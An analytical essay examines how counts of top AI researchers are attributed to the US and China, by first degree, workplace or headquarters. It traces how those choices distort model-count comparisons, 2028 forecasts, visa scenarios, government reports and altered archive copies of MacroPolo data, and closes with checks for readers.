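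Three accounts now match the 2025 model count. In one, the number of models depends only on workplace talent three years earlier. In the other two, talent affects the count immediately, whichever rule assigns researchers to countries, but a shortage of compute holds China back. The delay account implies about 1.2 Chinese models for each American one in 2028, while the compute accounts imply that the ratio will stay near 0.6 unless talent or compute shifts. The 2028 counts should therefore be more informative than any data available now.

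Causation may also run in the other direction, because researchers want to work where the chips are. One doctoral supervisor told Fry and Glennon that students find companies with big computing clusters more attractive. If a lead in frontier models draws researchers into a country, the workplace ratio will track the model ratio even if the extra researchers contribute little. The workplace rule matches models best, but it is also the rule most likely to be partly a result of them. Counting researchers by first degree avoids this problem, since people choose their undergraduate university years before they join a laboratory.

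Secrecy affects both the talent ratio and the model ratio. American companies publish less of their work, so some of their researchers are missing from the NeurIPS count. The number missing is unknown, but adding 2,000 such people to the 2025 sample would lower the workplace ratio from 1.2 to 0.76. That would remove most of the gap between the talent ratio and the model ratio without relying on a delay or compute as an explanation.

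Companies have stopped disclosing much of what an analyst would need to compare models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came out without their training code. Stanford HAI cautions that it can't fully substantiate its comparison of American and Chinese training compute, because American developers have not reported theirs. A model that a company uses only internally may never enter a public database.

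Developers can also draw on research talent in other countries through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Ahmed's headline lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. A Chinese model trained partly on an American model's answers depends in part on the work of researchers whom every workplace count assigns to the United States. Distillation would therefore make China's model ratio higher than its own talent and compute could explain.

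Most NeurIPS authors are probably not building notable models. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 38 of the 50 American models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens in China. A professor in Michigan adds as much to the American talent count as a researcher at OpenAI, but contributes much less to the American model count. A better test would use only researchers at companies. The career histories behind the 2025 sample list employers, so someone with access to them could run this test.

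### Who appears on the contributor lists

Lists of the people who worked on a particular model avoid the mismatch between professors and company staff. *The Economist* put the share of GPT-5 contributors with a Chinese degree at 15 percent. That is low compared with the 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions who have a Chinese first degree, and lower still compared with Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where a leaked list described half the staff as being from China.

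| Group | Who is in it | What counts as Chinese | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 contributors | 483 people, including marketing, design and leadership | Any degree from a Chinese institution | 15% |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors at US institutions | Published researchers, including students and professors | First degree from a Chinese institution | 35% |
| Meta's superintelligence laboratory | People on a leaked staff list | "From China", with no definition | About 50% |

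The three percentages measure different things. Someone with an American first degree and a Chinese master's counts as Chinese in the GPT-5 figure but not in the NeurIPS one. The broader definition can only raise the GPT-5 figure, so on a first-degree definition it would be 15 percent or less, and the gap would be at least as wide.

The mix of jobs on the list could instead narrow the gap. The 15 percent is about 72 people. If all 72 were researchers, and researchers made up half of the list, their share among researchers would be 30 percent. If researchers made up only 43 percent of the list, or about 207 people, that share would reach 35 percent. *The Economist* gives no breakdown by job. A gap would remain if most people on the list were researchers and engineers, but it could disappear if many worked in marketing and design.

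Student numbers probably explain little. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, removing students would lower the Chinese-origin share of top-tier researchers in the United States only from 29 to about 28 percent.

If a gap remains after separating researchers from other staff, OpenAI may hire fewer China-educated researchers than American universities and other companies do, or China-educated researchers in America may be more likely than others to publish at NeurIPS. Testing these explanations would require the same breakdown for several companies, but contributor lists vary in whom they include.

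The Meta figure is even harder to use because "from China" could refer to birth, citizenship or education. The separate memo on the laboratory's first 11 researchers specifies birthplace, but the group is too small to show much about Meta's hiring in general. Although seven of the 11 were born in China, the group is almost wholly American by doctorate or workplace.

The rules give much more similar results for China. The researchers named on DeepSeek's papers work for a Chinese company and mostly trained in China, and Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, trace most of those with foreign experience back to China too. Nearly every rule therefore credits China with most of that team. The choice between first degree and workplace matters mainly for American laboratories, where it determines which country gets credit for a large group of researchers.

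## How attribution errors mislead forecasts and policy

Most people see talent counts in forecasts or policy arguments, often without the rule used to assign researchers to countries. The Economist, for example, projected that if the past decade's trend continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one by 2028.

### Two to one by 2028

The magazine doesn't explain how it calculated its forecast, but a straight-line projection gives the same result. Its workplace shares for 2025 were 37 percent for China and 32 percent for the United States. MacroPolo's original shares for 2022 were 28 and 42 percent, so China gained 9 points in three years and the United States lost 10. Three more years at the same rate would give 46 and 22 percent, or 2.1 to 1.

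The table repeats the calculation with the other published shares, using the unrounded Carnegie figures that The Information reported.

| 2025 shares | 2022 shares | China in 2028 | US in 2028 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | MacroPolo, as first published | 46% | 22% | 2.1 |
| Carnegie Endowment | MacroPolo, as first published | 53% | 26% | 2.0 |
| Carnegie Endowment | Carnegie Endowment, revised | 54% | 22% | 2.5 |
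| The Economist | Carnegie Endowment, revised | 47% | 18% | 2.7 |

Rounding Carnegie's 2025 shares to whole numbers would raise the second ratio to 2.1. The four results are fairly close, but all assume that the change from 2022 to 2025 will repeat exactly. That can't go on for long, because the linear trend in the first row would bring the American share to zero in about 2035.

The change may already be slowing. With MacroPolo's original figures for 2022, China gained 17 points from 2019 to 2022 and then 9 on The Economist's count, while the United States lost 17 and then 10. If the pace slowed again in the same proportion, the 2028 ratio would be 1.6. With Carnegie's revised figures, the American decline barely slowed, at about 12 points in each period. Whether the trend appears to be slowing or steady therefore depends on the unexplained revision of the 2022 shares.

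Extending a line also magnifies sampling error. The 2028 share equals twice the 2025 share minus the 2022 share, so any error in the 2025 figure counts double. If the American share has a margin of about 3 points in each year, as it does after correcting for co-authors, the projected 22 percent has a margin of about 6 points. Even if China's 46 percent were exact, the ratio of China's share to the American share could range from 1.6 to 2.9.

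The attribution rule also changes within the forecast. The Economist describes the 37 and 32 percent as people working in Chinese and American *organisations*, which suggests the headquarters rule. It then projects the number of researchers *based* in each country. Microsoft's Beijing staff would count as American in the percentages and Chinese in the projection.

A forecaster who assigned researchers to countries by first degree would not have to wait until 2028, because the ratio was already 4.4 to 1 in 2025. Extending the trend in first-degree shares to 2028 gives a ratio of about 10 to 1.

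None of these calculations measures capability. They count authors at one conference by the country of their workplace or university, extrapolate the trend and take a ratio. Using them to draw conclusions about AI systems means assuming that each researcher adds the same amount to a country's models, regardless of the chips and money available. That assumption already failed in 2025, when China led in NeurIPS authors but not in notable models. If talent and compute combine in the way that fits the 2025 data, then even with twice as many authors working in China as in the United States, China would produce only about 0.85 models for each American one.

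The line also projects trends in publishing habits. If the American publication rate fell by 42 percent relative to the Chinese one, The Economist's ratio would rise from 1.16 to 2 without anyone moving, graduating or being hired. The magazine cautions that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. The blurb for its audio edition, The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, omits both that caution and the "if" attached to the projection, and says that China's lead over the West "is set to expand".

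### The visa scenario

MacroPolo estimated that if the United States cancelled the visas and immigration status of every researcher of Chinese origin, it would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers and two-thirds of its lead over China.

Rounded shares are enough to check the result. The United States had 59 percent of top-tier researchers and China had 11 percent, a lead of 48 points. If the United States loses 29 percent of its top-tier researchers, its share falls by 17 points to 42 percent. If all of those people go to China, China's share rises to 28 percent and the American lead falls to 14 points.

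The scenario depends heavily on MacroPolo's assumption that everyone affected would return to the country of their first degree, because a move to a third country narrows the American lead by only half as much as a move to China. If *s* is the share of those leaving who go to China, the remaining lead is 48 − 17 × (1 + *s*) points.

| Share of leavers who go to China | US share | China's share | US lead in points |
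|---|---|---|---|
| All, as MacroPolo assumed | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 10 out of 13 | 42% | 24% | 18 |
| Half | 42% | 20% | 22 |
| None | 42% | 11% | 31 |

The second row uses the destinations of the 13 people who left American institutions in Sheehan and Zhuang's Carnegie Endowment study. The sample is small, and those people chose to leave. Researchers whom the government forced out might be more likely to go to China, because they would have less time to find a job elsewhere, or less likely, because many had already decided not to live there.

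This scenario uses researchers' first degrees to infer who came from China, who would lose the right to stay, and where they would go. First degrees identify who came from China fairly well. But an analyst needs citizenship data to tell who would lose the right to stay, and information about job offers, families and other countries' visa rules to predict where they would go. A degree earned in Beijing 15 years ago is weak evidence about any of those.

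Employers could also reduce the loss. If Google moved an affected researcher from California to Zurich, the United States would lose that researcher under the location rule but not under the headquarters rule.

The same exercise gives a different result with the 2025 data. About 1,270 of the 3,514 people in Carnegie's sample who worked in the United States had Chinese first degrees. If all of them moved to China, the American share would fall from 34 to 22 percent and China's would rise from 41 to 53 percent, or 2.4 times the American share. In effect, the visa scenario would bring about the 2028 projection at once. If half went to third countries instead, China's share would still be 2.1 times the American share. Where these researchers went would matter less than in 2019, when it determined how much of a large American lead survived. China now leads by workplace, and the United States would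 lose more than a third of its researchers in either case.

### How 47 percent changed its meaning

MacroPolo's finding that 47 percent of top researchers in 2022 had Chinese first degrees circulated widely, often without the words "first degrees". Some people combined it with a second chart, which showed China passing the United States in 2025 as the leading workplace of top AI researchers, to argue that China had overtaken the United States in AI across the board. The economist Xi Chunying (2026) responded to them in July in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

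Xi accepted the trends but not the conclusion. The 47 percent figure is based on where people studied as undergraduates, and many of them had since left for American doctoral programs and laboratories. The workplace chart counts only the first authors of NeurIPS papers, so it can't measure a country's whole research workforce, let alone its strength in AI.

In the same 2022 data, 28 percent of top researchers worked in China, so reading the 47 percent as a workplace figure overstates China's share by 19 points. Comparing it with the 42 percent who worked in the United States puts China 5 points ahead, when it actually trailed by 14. By the time the charts circulated in 2026, China did lead by workplace, so people who misread the old figure got the current ranking right by accident.

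The Economist loosened the wording when it reported that half of the 2025 authors "began their careers in China", and City AM repeated the phrase in an article about Britain falling behind. Most research careers begin in graduate school, and The Economist found that three-fifths of the China-educated authors had continued their studies in China. By that standard, about 31 percent of all authors began their careers there. The other China-educated authors, about 20 percent of the total, began their careers abroad, but a British reader worried about attracting doctoral students would conclude that they had stayed in China.

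Headlines have also given opposite impressions of the same study without misreporting a number. On September 28, 2026, Stan covered Carnegie's 2025 results under a headline about China overtaking the United States. Ten days later, The Straits Times covered the same data under a headline about China struggling to recruit foreign researchers. The first headline is based on the location rule, and the second is based on Carnegie's 30-to-1 ratio.

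The 30 to 1 ratio is a poor measure of foreign recruitment. Some of the roughly 42 US-educated people it counts in China may be Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and came home, and it would wrongly treat them as foreign recruits. It also leaves out anyone China recruited from Britain, India or Singapore. The ratio therefore does not establish the headline, though the headline is probably right, since Carnegie's totals imply that only about 100 people in China have a first degree from any other country.

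### The Council of Economic Advisers

In January 2025 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, used MacroPolo's figures in its report on AI talent. The report says that 59 percent of top researchers worked in "U.S. companies" in 2019 and 42 percent in 2022, but MacroPolo had counted researchers at institutions, including universities and their graduate students. The difference is large, since fewer than half of the researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found still at American institutions in 2025 worked for companies.

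A footnote defines the country as the one where the company has its headquarters, and notes that individuals may work elsewhere. The next footnote covers an even more select group of researchers, 65 percent of whom were in "U.S. companies" in 2019. For 2022, it gives the share "working in the United States" as 57 percent. The basis for assigning a country changes from headquarters to work location, so a reader can't tell whether this explains part of the 8-point fall.

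The council also concluded that the United States still produces more top researchers than China. An earlier newspaper report on MacroPolo's data, *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent*, had described China as the biggest producer by some measures, with almost half of top researchers, compared with about 18 percent from American universities. Both called their results production, but the newspaper counted first degrees and the council counted doctorates.

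The council had no direct count of doctorates, so it worked backwards from the people now in China:

1. Of every 100 top researchers working in China, about 75 had Chinese doctorates and 11 had American ones.
2. About 91 percent of top researchers with Chinese doctorates work in China, so those 75 people imply about 83 such researchers worldwide.
3. About 6.7 percent of top researchers with American doctorates work in China, so the 11 people imply about 159 worldwide.
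4. Dividing 159 by 83 gives 1.9, or 90 percent more from the United States.

The third step is sensitive to small errors because it divides by a small percentage. If the true share were 7.7 or 5.7 percent instead of 6.7, the ratio would be about 1.7 or 2.2. The United States would still lead under the doctorate rule, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 90 percent.

The doctorate rule also hides most of what immigration contributes. The council applied MacroPolo's migration rates to American doctorates in AI-related subjects and found that almost exactly as many people left after their doctorates as arrived. Carnegie started from first degrees and found a net American gain equal to 21 percent of its 2025 sample. The two results are compatible because many foreign researchers arrive as graduate students. An official who saw only the council's calculation might think that immigration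 adds nothing on balance. Carnegie's alone might lead an official to think that work visas are the main channel, although student visas matter at least as much.

The Council of Economic Advisers recommended making it easier for foreign researchers to work in the United States. It cited survey evidence that 60 percent of non-citizen AI doctorates in the country had immigration difficulties, compared with 12 percent of their counterparts elsewhere. The recommendation doesn't depend on the disputed word "companies". But a printout of the report, with its figures unchanged, is among the documents of a House of Representatives hearing on May 7, 2025.

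### Openness and restriction

The main policy at issue is a May 2020 proclamation by President Trump that restricts entry by some Chinese graduate students and researchers. According to the White House, it bars people at graduate level and above from entering on student (F) or exchange visitor (J) visas if they have ties to entities supporting China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. Under that strategy, civilian and military institutions share technology. TIME reports that the US revoked the visas of around 1,000 Chinese scholars as a result. That total excludes people whom consulates refused and people who never applied.

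The proclamation applies to people according to their citizenship and institutional ties, and talent counts record neither. A count by first degree includes a Canadian citizen who went to Tsinghua in China's total, even though the proclamation does not apply to that person. It leaves out a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio and later worked at a Chinese military university, although the proclamation might apply in that case.

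The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless names tighter visa rules and a growing job market in China as the two likely reasons why China keeps more of its graduates. The visa explanation is plausible for recent students, but much of the change came too early for the proclamation to explain it. China's retention rate rose by 23 points between the 2019 and 2022 conferences and by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. Many authors at the 2022 conference had probably chosen a graduate school before May 2020. The pandemic also kept students at home in those years. MacroPolo (2019) had warned that data on where researchers work might lag behind policy, because settled researchers take time to respond.

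A better test would compare graduates of Chinese universities that the proclamation covers with graduates of similar universities that it doesn't, before and after 2020. If the restrictions were responsible, the share going to the United States should have fallen more among graduates of the covered universities. The career histories behind the 2025 sample include each person's university, so the comparison would be feasible if the covered universities could be identified.

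Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019. People who favour openness argue that the United States gains more from Chinese researchers than it loses. Damien Ma, in the article that 凤凰网 summarised, called for the proclamation to be rescinded, arguing that much of America's progress at the AI frontier relies on people from China. Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, makes a similar case for foreign-born researchers in general. A Carnegie Endowment working paper accepts that China has used students to acquire technology, but finds the restrictions too broad, particularly for doctoral students who would have stayed and contributed. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that limiting access risks harming American science more than China.

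The security argument starts with what individuals might take with them. A State Department spokesperson told APS News (2025) that the government would not tolerate theft of American research to build up China's military power. *From Ph.D. to PLA*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in September 2025, reported on Chinese students at six American universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It argued that visa policy lets Chinese defence institutions use American laboratories to train their people, and recommended that the State Department impose new restrictions, according to Daily Trojan's *House committee recommends stricter restrictions for Chinese national students*.

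The committee also argued that taxpayers bear the cost. According to Fox News, the committee found that Chinese nationals at one university made up more than 20 percent of doctoral students but paid 0.2 percent of tuition revenue. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because American students in the same laboratories probably contribute little tuition too. Universities normally pay doctoral students in science to do research, whatever their nationality.

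Retention rates can't settle this dispute. Suppose that of 100 China-educated researchers, 87 stay in the United States and ten go to China, as in the 2019 group. Supporters of openness care most about the 87, while supporters of restriction can reply that one of the ten working on weapons could outweigh many who stayed, and headcounts don't show what anyone works on. A blanket ban would also keep out the 87, most of whom might then spend their careers in China. A ban limited to people with military ties would avoid most of that loss if officials could identify them reliably, but nobody has published a retention rate for that group.

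Restrictions can also affect many people beyond their targets. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

American policy on Chinese students changed sharply in 2025 while the talent data stayed the same. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio pledged to "aggressively revoke" their visas, and in June Trump announced a trade deal that welcomed them, according to The Wire China's *London Deal Offers Little Solace for Chinese Students* (2025). Shivaram (2025) reported that Trump would then allow 600,000 Chinese students to get visas over two years. At the same time, the Department of Homeland Security proposed making students reapply after four years, less time than most American doctorates take. Admitting more undergraduates while making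 the path harder for doctoral students could raise the number of Chinese students but lower the number of future NeurIPS authors.

### Two versions called 3.0

Figures can also go wrong because the web page that carries them changes. Saved copies of the page at MacroPolo's archive address show this happening between late 2025 and late 2026.

A copy of MacroPolo's site from October 2025 still has an original article with its note on method. In a closing notice on a December 2025 copy, MacroPolo said that it had ceased operations and that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". By June 2026 the same address carried MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0" and described as an update with 2025 conference data. Its figures conflict with the original series and with Carnegie's 2026 edition, which is also called v3.0.

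| | Original series | Archive copy, June 2026 | Carnegie Endowment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top researchers with Chinese first degrees | 29% (2019), 47% (2022) | 38% (2024) | 57% |
| Top researchers at US institutions | 59% (2019), 42% (2022) | 59%, up from 51% in 2017 | 34% |
| China-educated researchers who work in China | 34% (2019) | 11%, down from 16% in 2019 | 69% |
| China-educated researchers who work in the US | 56% (2019) | 72% | about 22% |

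Different years or conferences can't explain all of this, because the archive copy puts China's retention in 2019 at 16 percent, while MacroPolo's own article put it at 34 percent. Some of the copy's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports 4,622 unique researchers among all authors at three conferences, which accepted 9,087 papers in total. With five authors per paper, the average researcher would have to appear on nearly ten papers. Elsewhere, the page describes the same 4,622 people as the authors from NeurIPS 2024 alone.

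The retention figure also conflicts with Carnegie's sample. If 38 percent of top researchers studied in China and 11 percent of those work there, China-educated people working in China make up only 4 percent of the total. In Carnegie's sample they make up about 40 percent. The 59 and 11 percent figures match the original 2019 shares of all top researchers who worked at American and Chinese institutions, respectively. Someone may have attached the 11 percent to the wrong group, but the copies do not show how the figures came about.

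Other pages at the address changed too. In a copy from May 2026, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* is dated June 9, 2020, and credited to Joy Dantong Ma, Matt Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot, but discusses authors from NeurIPS 2024. It puts the number of China-educated researchers working in the United States at 1,264, which is 72 percent of 38 percent of 4,622. It also recommends policies that are not in the 2020 article on MacroPolo's original site, such as automatic work authorisation for graduates with American doctorates in AI-related fields. A home page stored in November 2026, MacroPolo's *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives the China-educated share as 47 percent instead of 38, and describes the archive as a platform that still produces analysis. The copies do not show who made the changes.

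The changed figures have already entered policy advice. Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, cites "Version 3.0" for the 38, 11 and 72 percent figures. Myers describes the China-educated researchers as "Chinese" and gives the 72 percent at American institutions as the share at American higher education institutions, which excludes everyone at a company. Myers recommends a new immigration pathway for AI workers.

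That recommendation might still be right. Ma reached a similar one from Carnegie's data, in which China keeps a rising share of its graduates, while in the archive's version the share is falling. If retention is rising, the United States needs openness to compete for people who now have good options at home, and if it is falling, openness protects a flow that favours the United States. Since the same advice follows from either trend, the retention figure is not evidence for it.

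### Checks for a reader

1. Find the rule. Replace "Chinese researchers" with the definition in the method note, such as "people with a first degree from a university in China", and see whether the sentence still supports the argument.
2. Find the group and the year. A figure in a 2026 article may describe a conference from 2022, and "top researchers" may include doctoral students.
3. Compare like with like. Both countries, and both ends of a trend, should use the same rule and the same edition of the data.
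4. Multiply the percentages out. A retention rate times a first-degree share should roughly agree with the published workplace share.
5. Trace the number to its earliest stored copy, and check that the organisation named on the page still publishes it.
6. For a forecast, change the starting year and the rule. Then look for the step that connects researchers to models.
7. For a policy claim, ask who the law would actually cover and where those people would go. Then reverse the figure and see whether the author could still make the same recommendation.
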